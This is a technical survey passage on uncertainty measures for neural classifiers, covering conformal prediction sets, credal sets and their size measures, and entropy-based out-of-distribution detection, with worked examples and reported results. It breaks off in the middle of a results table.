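Comparing the members of an ensemble does not reveal a mistake they all share, but correctly labelled examples kept out of training can still show how often the network is wrong. Conformal prediction uses such examples to turn a network's output into a prediction set, which is a set of plausible labels with a guarantee on how often it contains the correct one. The number of labels in the set can then be used to measure uncertainty.

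### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained network as it is and needs $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set. It has three steps:

1. Score each calibration example by the probability that the network gives to its correct label.
2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down.
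3. For a new input, keep every label whose probability is at least the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If that score is 0.15, the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives the set {cat, dog}, which has size 2.

The guarantee follows from counting. The correct label of the new input also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. The set misses the correct label only if that score is below the threshold, which means that it is one of the ten lowest of the 100. This happens 10% of the time, so in general

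$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the prediction set. The network need not be accurate or calibrated. A poor network gives many correct labels a low probability, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. The sets are not needlessly large either: Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, cite an upper limit on the coverage of $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$ when no two scores are equal.

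The guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. If one question in twenty is about Swahili, the sets could miss the correct answer to every Swahili question and still reach 90% coverage overall. Javanmardi and colleagues point out that a threshold on the probabilities tends to favour easy examples. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) reduce this problem by adding labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. If the network's probabilities were the true ones, APS would give the smallest sets that reach the required coverage at every input. With real networks, it only spreads coverage more evenly across inputs.

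The scoring rule also affects set size. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) compares a plain threshold with APS on the same network at 99% coverage, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The average set contained 10.6 labels with the threshold and 16.6 with APS. Set sizes are therefore comparable between inputs only under the same rule, error rate and network.

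### Making the set size differentiable

The set size is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Stutz and colleagues replace the count with a sum of sigmoids, functions that rise smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$N_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{p_k - \tau}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold and the temperature $T$ controls how gradual the transition is. As $T$ approaches zero, the sum approaches the ordinary count. *C-Adapter* (2024) describes each term as the probability that the class is in the set. With a threshold of 0.15 and a temperature of 0.05, the smooth size is 1.00 + 0.73 + 0.27 = 2.00 for the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 2.04 for (0.69, 0.21, 0.1). The ordinary count is 2 for both.

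The temperature has to be low compared with the threshold. In this example, a class with zero probability still adds 0.05 to the sum. That hardly matters with three classes, but with 100 classes, a network that is certain of one label would have a smooth size of 5.7.

Conformal training includes the smooth set size in the loss. At each training step, it splits a batch in half, computes a threshold from one half using a smooth form of sorting, and measures the size of the prediction sets on the other half. The loss penalises sets with more than one label, and an optional term penalises sets that lack the correct label. After training, Stutz and colleagues discard the thresholds and run ordinary split conformal prediction with new calibration examples, so the guarantee still holds exactly.

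Recomputing the threshold at each step prevents the network from shrinking its sets merely by becoming more certain. If the network becomes more certain throughout the calibration half without learning anything, some correct labels will get very low probabilities, the threshold will fall, and other sets will grow. A related method by Bellotti keeps the threshold fixed during training. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, Bellotti's method produced larger final sets than ordinary training on three of five datasets. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters, the sizes were 3.48 and 2.66 labels.

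Stutz and colleagues found it hard to train with thresholds on probabilities, so they used log-probabilities, which they think let more of the gradient through. The softmax derivatives support this explanation. At a 1% error rate, the threshold depends on the calibration examples whose correct labels have the lowest probabilities. If the network is confidently wrong about a photograph of a fox and gives "fox" a probability of 0.001, the derivative of that probability with respect to the fox logit is 0.001, whereas the derivative of its logarithm is 0.999. With log-probabilities, the examples that set the threshold can therefore strongly affect the weights.

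At 99% coverage, conformal training with the optional term reduced the average set size on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Plain threshold: before | After | APS: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

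The reductions range from 2% to 19% with the plain threshold and from 11% to 32% with APS. The gains on CIFAR with the plain threshold are small, probably because Stutz and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed network there. Without the optional term, the sets for CIFAR-100 with the plain threshold grew slightly, to 10.78.

The method also needs large batches. Training failed to converge with 100 MNIST images per batch. Only 50 images in each batch were available for calibration, so the threshold for a 1% error rate depended almost entirely on the lowest score. *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* (2024) analyses conformal training as an estimate of the expected set size from samples, which is noisy when the sample is small.

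Smaller sets do not necessarily mean that the network has learned more. When Stutz and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the accuracy of the top label was sometimes 2 to 6% lower than with ordinary training, even though the sets were smaller. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which label ranks highest, while set size at 99% coverage depends largely on the hardest examples. They could also shrink the sets for a chosen class by giving the size of those sets more weight. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the chosen class's set size by 20% or more for many classes, including cats, but usually made sets slightly larger on average.

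### Full conformal prediction and refitting

Split conformal prediction computes the set from the output distribution and a threshold shared by all inputs, so the fair coin and "kichwa", which both have the output (0.5, 0.5), always get the same set. If a network is confidently wrong, the set contains one label, as it does when the network is confidently right. The size of a single split conformal set therefore separates epistemic uncertainty from noise no better than entropy does.

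For each candidate label, full conformal prediction adds the new input with that label to the calibration examples and refits the network on all of them. It then scores every example again, computes a new threshold, and keeps the candidate if its new probability is high enough. The coverage guarantee is the same. The usual argument for the extra computation is that the method can train on all the labelled data, which should make the network better and the sets smaller.

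Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) that the sets can also be larger. On CIFAR-10 and on CoraML, a graph dataset, full conformal prediction did worse when there were few calibration examples and caught up as their number grew. They explain that fitting to the calibration examples improves the network, which makes the sets smaller, but fitting to the candidate label raises that label's probability even if it is wrong, which can make the sets larger. They call this rise the formability of the network at that input.

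For a Bayesian learner, formability has an exact relation to the posterior over the network's weights. Let $p_w(c)$ be the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to label $c$ for the new input, and let $\bar p(c)$ be its average over the posterior. By Bayes' rule, adding the label $c$ multiplies the plausibility of each $w$ by $p_w(c)/\bar p(c)$. The average of $p_w(c)$ after refitting is therefore $\mathbb{E}[p_w(c)^2]/\bar p(c)$, and the rise is

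$$\Phi_c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_w(c)^2\big]}{\bar p(c)} - \bar p(c) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big[p_w(c)\big]}{\bar p(c)}$$

So the posterior variance of a label's probability equals its current average probability times the rise that refitting causes.

A coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible, illustrates this. The probability of heads is 1/2, and after one observed head it rises by 1/6 to 2/3. Multiplying the initial probability by the rise gives 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which is the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the observer knows that the coin is fair, the probability does not rise and the variance is zero. One imagined toss therefore distinguishes the two coins, even though their output distributions are the same.

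Summed over the labels, this variance equals the average collision probability of the plausible models minus the collision probability of their average prediction. Mutual information is a similar difference, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the models' predictions. The objection by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance therefore applies to the variance too. For example, the variance of the probability of heads is 1/4 for a coin that always lands on the same unknown side, three times its value for a coin of unknown bias.

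Zargarbashi and colleagues isolated the effect by drawing data from three overlapping clusters, one for each class, and refitting a small classifier. For an input among many calibration examples, refitting raised the probability of the wrong labels by at most 0.13. For an input far from all calibration examples, it raised the probability of every label by 0.3 to 0.4 while the threshold hardly moved, so all three labels entered the set.

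They then tested whether output entropy responds to this kind of ignorance. They measured it at the centre of the three clusters, where each class is almost equally likely, while moving the clusters together until they coincided. The noise at the centre stayed close to its maximum throughout, but the number of labelled examples nearby increased, giving the learner more evidence there. Output entropy stayed roughly constant, averaging between 0.82 and 0.92 of its maximum over five random draws of the data, while the variance computed from the refits fell from 0.276 to 0.061.

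A second test kept the clusters apart and moved the input. At the centre, where noise is high, the entropy was 0.92 of its maximum. Far beyond all the data, where the true classes hardly overlap, it was 0.99. The variance was 0.17 at the centre and 0.37 far away. Entropy was therefore high in both places, because of noise at the centre and ignorance far from the data. The high entropy far from the data comes partly from the classifier's design, because its features fade to zero there and leave only a nearly uniform bias.

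For real networks the relation is only approximate, because researchers refit a single set of weights instead of averaging over a posterior. The size of the rise then also depends on how strongly they train on the added example. But refitting can find a quite different solution that fits the candidate label well, and the Laplace approximation would miss this solution because it stays near the current weights.

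Zargarbashi and colleagues tested how well the variance from refitting and other scores detect wrong predictions. On images and graphs, the variance was close to the best score. This also held when they grouped CIFAR-10 images by how much about 50 human annotators had disagreed on each one, so the variance doesn't detect errors only by picking out ambiguous images. The difference in size between the full and split sets detected errors poorly on every kind of data, because it depends only on whether each label crosses a threshold, not on how much its probability changed.

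Output entropy did better on language models. The test used small Llama and Qwen models from 2024, answering four-choice exam questions. Refitting required too much computation, so the researchers approximated it with one small step on a few added weights. They also computed entropy from a separate model trained on an additional fixed set of calibration questions. The result is weak evidence about exact refitting, but it shows that a crude version does not beat a score already available from one forward pass.

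The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 refits for each image. Refitting only a small final part of the network made the experiments on images feasible.

### Credal sets from conformal scores

A prediction set contains labels, while a credal set contains probability distributions over labels that the learner treats as plausible. A credal set is convex, so it also contains every mixture of its members. Javanmardi and colleagues give an example in which label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. If the true distribution is in this set, the prediction set {A, B} contains the correct label at least 90% of the time for this input. A single estimated distribution cannot give such a guarantee, because it comes with no bound on its error.

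*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) derives a credal set from split conformal prediction. The method starts with a p-value for each label, which is the fraction of scores that are no higher than the label's own, counting both the calibration scores and the new example's score. Suppose 39 of the 99 calibration scores are at most 0.7, 11 are at most 0.2 and four are at most 0.1. The p-values for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are then 0.40, 0.12 and 0.05. The prediction set at a given error rate contains the labels whose p-values exceed that rate, so at 10% it is again {cat, dog}.

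Chau and colleagues use the p-values as upper limits on probabilities, so the probability of any group of labels can be at most the largest p-value in the group. They raise the largest p-value overall to 1, because otherwise no distribution could satisfy the limits. In the example, "fox" has a probability of at most 0.05, and "dog" and "fox" together have a probability of at most 0.12. Every distribution in the credal set therefore gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.88.

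This lets us measure uncertainty without choosing one error rate. One such score averages the logarithm of the set size over all error rates. For the p-values (1, 0.12, 0.05), the set contains three labels at error rates below 5%, two between 5% and 12%, and one above that. The score is 0.05 log 3 + 0.07 log 2, or 0.10 nats. If the p-value of "dog" were 0.90 instead of 0.12, the set at a 10% error rate would be the same, but the score would be 0.64 nats.

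To see how much such differences matter, they let a network decline the inputs with the highest uncertainty and averaged its accuracy on the rest, for shares of declined inputs from 0 to 90%. With a plain threshold as the scoring rule, the results in per cent were:

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, best of three error rates | 86.08 | 95.96 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
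| Log set size, averaged over error rates | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Output entropy | 87.31 | 95.10 | 85.05 | 85.14 |
| Maximum probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |

The averaged score gained between 0.85 and 1.86 percentage points over the best fixed set size. The gain comes from information in the network's probabilities that the fixed threshold had discarded, because the p-values are computed from those same probabilities. The averaged score clearly beat entropy on two datasets, matched it on CIFAR-100, and was slightly behind maximum probability on Tiny ImageNet. With APS and two of its variants as the scoring rule, maximum probability did better than all five credal scores on every dataset and network tested.

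Chau and colleagues state that their scores measure total uncertainty and do not isolate the epistemic part. For example, a network that correctly assigns equal probability to heads and tails for a fair coin gives every calibration toss a score of 0.5, so both outcomes have a p-value of 1. The credal set then contains every possible distribution, as it would if nothing were known about the coin, and more calibration data would not shrink it.

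### Why these scores fail in regression

Chau and colleagues prove that, for a network that predicts a number, the p-values cannot distinguish between inputs under common constructions. The simplest construction scores a candidate value by its distance from the prediction. Suppose a network predicts heights and 90% of its calibration errors are below 8 centimetres. Every person then gets an interval of roughly 8 centimetres on either side of the prediction, whether the training data included thousands of similar people or none.

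The theorem also covers methods whose intervals are wider for some inputs than for others. It requires that at every input the possible scores include all values from the smallest calibration score upwards. Moving away from the prediction then gives the same sequence of p-values at every input, though the distances at which they occur can differ. Any uncertainty measure that uses only the p-values ignores these distances, so it is the same for all inputs. For example, with 99 calibration examples, the highest entropy over the 100 possible p-values is always log 100, or 4.61 nats.

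Distinguishing between inputs requires keeping the interval widths or using scores whose sequence of p-values varies from input to input. An interval's width depends on the unit of measurement, as does the entropy of a Gaussian output. The width measures missing knowledge only if the method widens intervals because knowledge is missing.

### Measuring the size of a credal set

Credal sets can also be built from an ensemble instead of conformal p-values. A common choice is the set of all mixtures of the members' outputs. Another is the set of all distributions that keep each class's probability between the lowest and highest values given by any member. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains a single network to output such intervals, so prediction needs only one forward pass. For $C$ classes, the network has $2C + 1$ outputs instead of $C$.

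In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) interpret a larger credal set as more epistemic uncertainty, and a set closer to the uniform distribution as more aleatoric uncertainty. They also build credal sets that contain the true label distribution with a chosen probability, averaged over inputs. This requires examples labelled with whole distributions, such as the votes of many annotators. In one version, the set consists of all distributions within some distance of the network's output. That distance is the same for every input, so the set's size is almost no help in identifying inputs with higher epistemic uncertainty.

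Volume is the most direct measure of size. With two classes, it is the length of the interval of plausible probabilities. For the ensemble members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the probability of the first class lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the length is 0.8. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) shows that volume is a sensible measure in this case because it is zero when only one distribution remains, never shrinks when the set grows, and does not depend on where the set lies.

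They object to volume when there are more than two classes, because continuity fails and small changes to the set's boundary can change its volume greatly. The effect grows with the number of classes $K$, since the set can have up to $K - 1$ dimensions. Shrinking the set by 1% in every direction reduces its volume by about 2% with three classes, but leaves less than a twenty-thousandth of it with 1,000 classes.

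Volume also fails for ensembles with fewer members than classes, such as ten networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, because it is always zero. With three classes, for example, the mixtures of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) form a line, which has no area, so their volume is zero even though the two members strongly disagree.

Entropy-based measures work for any number of classes. The upper entropy is the highest entropy of any distribution in the credal set, and the lower entropy is the lowest. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which upper entropy measures total uncertainty, lower entropy measures the aleatoric part, and their difference measures the epistemic part. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the upper entropy is 0.693 nats, at the mixture (0.5, 0.5), and the lower entropy is 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats happens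 to equal the mutual information for this pair.

The difference between the maximum and minimum entropy over the credal set handles complete ignorance better than mutual information does. If every bias of a coin is plausible, the credal set contains all distributions and the difference is 0.69 nats, the maximum, whereas mutual information is only 0.19. But a learner who has ruled out everything except "always heads" and "always tails" gets the same difference, because the credal set is convex and therefore includes every mixture of the two. The credal set also does not record how plausible each member is. After ten heads in a row, a fair coin is improbable but not impossible, so someone has to choose a cut-off that determines whether the set still includes it.

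The difference between a credal set's maximum and minimum entropy depends on where the set lies as well as how wide it is. If the probability of heads is between 45% and 55%, the difference is 0.005 nats. If it is between 0 and 10%, an equally wide interval, the difference is 0.325 nats, 65 times as large. Mutual information has the same weakness, but for an ensemble of two members that predict the ends of the interval, it is only about seven times as large in the second case.

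*Epistemic Deep Learning* avoids this dependence by measuring size as the gap between the upper and lower probability of a class. In the example with labels A, B and C, the gap is 0.1 for each label. The gap is easy to compute, and a small ensemble does not by itself make it zero.

Upper and lower entropy can take more computation. When the credal set consists of an ensemble's outputs and their mixtures, the lower entropy is the smallest entropy of any ensemble member, because no mixture has a lower entropy. The upper entropy requires a search over the mixing weights. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares this with the set defined by probability intervals, where both entropies require a search over all the class probabilities. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) treats a broader family of credal sets, for which earlier researchers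 had called the upper entropy a "difficult problem", and gives an approximation with bounds above and below the true value. For the conformal credal sets of Chau and colleagues, the upper entropy takes one pass over the sorted p-values, and the lower entropy is always zero.

### Which measures have a useful gradient

Like set size, conformal p-values are counts, so neither they nor the credal scores based on them have a useful gradient. Measures built directly from an ensemble's probabilities do have gradients, but some of these reach only a few members:

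| Measure of size | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Ordinary set size, conformal p-values | Zero almost everywhere |
| Smooth set size | Non-zero, but small for labels far from the threshold |
| Variance from refitting | Requires differentiating through the refit |
| Gap between upper and lower probability | Reaches only the members with the highest and lowest probability |
| Lower entropy of an ensemble's mixtures | Reaches only the member with the lowest entropy |
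| Upper entropy of an ensemble's mixtures | Reaches the members in the maximising mixture, but is zero if that mixture is uniform |
| Volume | Zero for an ensemble with too few members |

An optimiser can use these gradients to reduce the difference between upper and lower entropy. If two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), their mixtures include (0.5, 0.5), so the upper entropy is already at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The optimiser would then raise the lower entropy, which is the entropy of (0.9, 0.1). This would make the first member less confident, even if its answer is correct.

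## Entropy and set size on out-of-distribution inputs

Training constrains a network's probabilities only where there are data, so the loss doesn't force entropy to rise on an out-of-distribution input. Whether it rises depends on the network's design and on how the input differs from the training data. In a common type of network, entropy provably approaches zero as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction. On out-of-distribution photographs, however, entropy usually rises enough to distinguish them from in-distribution ones much better than chance.

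### Recent results on pre-trained vision models

To test a score, researchers mix images from the network's own source with images from elsewhere and compute the AUROC, counting the foreign images as positive cases. Most comparisons include two rivals of entropy, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests ways to detect shifted data in models for tables, defines both. The first is energy, which uses the logits without turning them into probabilities:

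$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

For the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the energy is −log 10, or −2.30. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged but lowers the energy to −3.30, so energy keeps some information that softmax discards. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy because one of their logits is usually large. The second alternative is nearest-neighbour distance, the average distance from an input's feature vector to those of the few nearest training examples.

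*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports energy and nearest-neighbour distance scores for DINOv2, a 2023 vision model pre-trained on unlabelled images. The in-distribution images came from ImageNet, and the out-of-distribution images came from four collections of wildlife, scenes and textures. The mean AUROC was 82.1% for energy and 92.2% for distance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the ImageNet images, 52% of the out-of-distribution images were also accepted using energy, and 28% using distance.

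These figures are for energy, not entropy. In older CIFAR-10 tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, energy and entropy scored within about half a point of each other, but energy was up to 4.5 points better on harder out-of-distribution images. Entropy would therefore probably also do much worse than distance on DINOv2, though this is an inference. The choice of entropy formula can also matter. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a generalised entropy score from 2023 that outperformed the best scores then available for already trained networks.

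Vision-language models such as CLIP instead measure how similar an image is to a written description of each class in a list, and a softmax turns these similarities into probabilities. *ΔEnergy* (2025) describes a standard method that uses the largest probability to detect foreign images, and entropy could be computed from the same distribution. But here "foreign" means only that the image's class is not on the list. A model trained on images from the web has probably seen many foxes, so if the list contains only "cat" and "dog", high entropy for a fox reflects the missing option more than a lack of knowledge about foxes.

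A network can also classify an out-of-distribution input correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes covariate shifts, which preserve the label, from semantic shifts, which introduce new classes. A cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift from photographs of cats. If the network recognises the cat, its entropy should be low, but a test that counts every cartoon as out-of-distribution would score low entropy as a failure. Some benchmarks in *ΔEnergy* avoid this by requiring a detector to separate shifted images of known classes from images of unknown classes, which is closer to a test for missing knowledge.

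### Why entropy can vanish far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that many networks give one class a probability close to 1 on inputs far enough from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, including networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

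The proof has three steps. First, each ReLU unit is on or off. In any region of inputs where no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its logits are an affine function of the input, $z = Vx + a$. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Second, take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $t$, which moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a convex region and later come back, because the region would then have to contain the stretch in between. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit is a straight-line function of $t$:

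$$z_k(tx) = t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$.

Third, the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ leads every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to $t$, so its probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0. The only exception is an exact tie for the largest slope. If the rows of $V$ are all different, ties occur only for a negligible set of directions, so the theorem holds for almost every ray.

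Suppose that two classes have a logit gap of 0.5 for each unit of distance:

| Distance | Logit gap | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

Softening the output with a temperature of 10 would only move the problem farther out, since the entropy would still fall to 0.04 nats at a distance of 100.

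Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Images have limited pixel values, so most of these inputs are not valid images. Pearce and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore has little relevance to photographs, text or sound. They are right about the theorem itself, but Hein and colleagues also clipped the multiplied noise back to the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%. So the problem extends to valid images, though a camera is unlikely to produce images like these. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum.

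Someone can also search for such images deliberately, and a differentiable score makes this easy because they can follow its gradient. Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in order to raise the network's confidence. The mean confidence reached 1.000 on all four datasets. The AUROC of maximum probability fell to between 0 and 3.5%, so the noise nearly always received higher confidence than the test images.

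The theorem doesn't cover every modern design. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, the rescaling step in transformers, keeps the logits bounded however large the input. The entropy then can't get arbitrarily close to zero, but it may still become very small, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives an entropy of only 0.0005 nats.

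### Designs with a guarantee

Some designs guarantee high entropy far from the data. Hein and colleagues give a proof for radial basis function networks, in which each training example adds a bump to the logits that fades with distance. The logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

where $x_l$ are the training inputs and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the bumps fade. Far from every training input all the logits are close to zero, so the probabilities are almost equal. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training input, $A$ the largest total difference between the weights $\alpha$ of two classes, and $K$ the number of classes. Every probability is then within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

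$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at any distance above 2.5.

To get a similar guarantee for a ReLU classifier, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, mix its output with a uniform distribution. They estimate two densities, $p_{\text{in}}$ for the familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ for images in general, and give each class the probability

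$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the ordinary softmax output, and the formula assumes that familiar and other inputs are equally likely beforehand. If the softmax output is (0.99, 0.01), the top probability becomes 0.985 when $p_{\text{in}}$ is a hundred times $p_{\text{out}}$ and 0.505 when $p_{\text{in}}$ is a hundredth of $p_{\text{out}}$.

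Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and Meinke and Hein require every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$. A wider Gaussian decays more slowly, so $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$ far from the data. There, the output approaches the uniform distribution and the entropy approaches its maximum, $\log K$. Mixing in the uniform distribution never changes which class ranks first.

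The same formula bounds the confidence throughout a ball around an input. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and computed, for each, the largest ball in which their model's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform value, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched these balls for images to which other detection methods give high confidence. On all five datasets, an ordinary network, an ensemble of five and a distance score in feature space failed in all 200 balls, meaning that the search always found an image scored as more familiar than the median genuine one. Their own model never failed, but the balls were chosen to guarantee that. The test shows how badly the other methods can do in the worst case, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise.

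The densities add little on ordinary out-of-distribution images. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 95.8% using an ordinary network's maximum probability, 98.2% for Meinke and Hein's model, and 98.8% for a network without densities that was trained to give uniform outputs on the same auxiliary images. So the improvement on ordinary images seems to come from training on outliers, and the guarantee from the densities. Accuracy changed little except on CIFAR-100, where the error rate rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

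Rashid and colleagues avoid estimating densities by adding an extra class for foreign inputs. Its logit is

$$z_{K+1} = w \cdot f^2 + b$$

where $f^2$ is the last-layer vector with every entry squared, and all the entries of $w$ are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to $f$, so the extra logit eventually overtakes them. Suppose that a single feature of size $r$ gives two ordinary classes the logits $0.5r$ and 0 and the extra class $0.05r^2$. At $r = 4$, the first class has a probability of 0.70. At $r = 10$ it ties with the extra class at about 0.50, and at $r = 20$ the extra class has a probability of 0.99995.

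With this remedy, a high probability for the extra class indicates a foreign input, but entropy still gives no warning. In the example, the entropy of the full output at $r = 20$ is again 0.0005 nats, because nearly all the probability is on the extra class. Someone who monitors only entropy would correctly conclude that the network's output is confident, but would not see that it classifies the input as foreign.

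Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on noise multiplied by 10,000. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, an ordinary network let through more than 99% of this noise on all five datasets, while their method and feature density let none through. They then averaged the share of foreign images let through over six more realistic sources, in per cent:

| Trained on | Ordinary network | Feature density | Extra class, ordinary logit | Extra class, squared features |
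|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6 | 35.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

Squaring the features makes hardly any difference on these images, so the provable part of the method matters mainly for extreme inputs. The two extra-class methods also trained on 300,000 auxiliary images, which the ordinary network and the density model did not. On MNIST, feature density did much worse than the confidence of the ordinary network, a LeNet. Mukhoti and colleagues found that digits and clothing have overlapping densities in a LeNet.

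### Why entropy still works on many images

Pearce and colleagues report that the confidence of ordinary networks can be used to detect out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to how deep networks extract features.

A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of the image matches its weights. Training adjusts the filters to detect features that distinguish the classes, such as the ears and muzzles that separate cats from dogs. An image of a building contains few of these features, so its last-layer vector tends to be shorter. Those that do occur rarely appear in a familiar combination, so the vector also points less directly towards any class's weight vector. Shortening the vector without changing its direction raises the entropy, while the effect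 of the change in direction depends on how the weight vectors are arranged.

When the weight vectors are equally long and evenly spread, which trained networks approximate, Pearce and colleagues prove that a larger angle to the nearest one lowers the maximum probability. The proof covers two classes, three classes, and the limit of many classes. They also combine the two effects into one approximate formula for the maximum probability with $K$ classes and weight vectors of length 1:

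$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\big[-\lVert f \rVert\,\big(\tfrac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\big)\big]}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the last-layer vector and the nearest weight vector. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a maximum probability of 0.9996. Shortening the vector to 6 or lowering the cosine to 0.5 each reduces the probability only to 0.98. The two changes together reduce it to 0.81 and raise the entropy from 0.004 to 0.89 nats.

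Two experiments support this account. In the first, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last-layer weights of a small network in various arrangements and trained the rest on three classes of digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% for every arrangement, but only evenly spread or freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for detecting images of clothing. In the second, they trained a network on digits reduced to nine by nine black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable features of the digits.

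The account also explains why confidence rises away from the data in toy plots with two inputs. With only two inputs there are hardly any features to filter, and the easiest way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example. Scaling up lengthens the last-layer vector, whereas photographs unlike the training data tend to produce shorter vectors, so the theorem is consistent with the good results on images.

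### Where the errors come from

Pearce and colleagues then asked why entropy fails when it does. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as foreign images. If feature density detects an image that entropy misses, the last-layer vector still contained the necessary information. They attribute that difference to extrapolation, where foreign inputs land in high-confidence regions, and to noise in the training data, which gives some familiar inputs high entropy. They attribute everything that density also misses to feature overlap, where familiar and foreign inputs have the same last-layer vectors. The results are in per cent:

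| Trained on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and noise | Lost to overlap |
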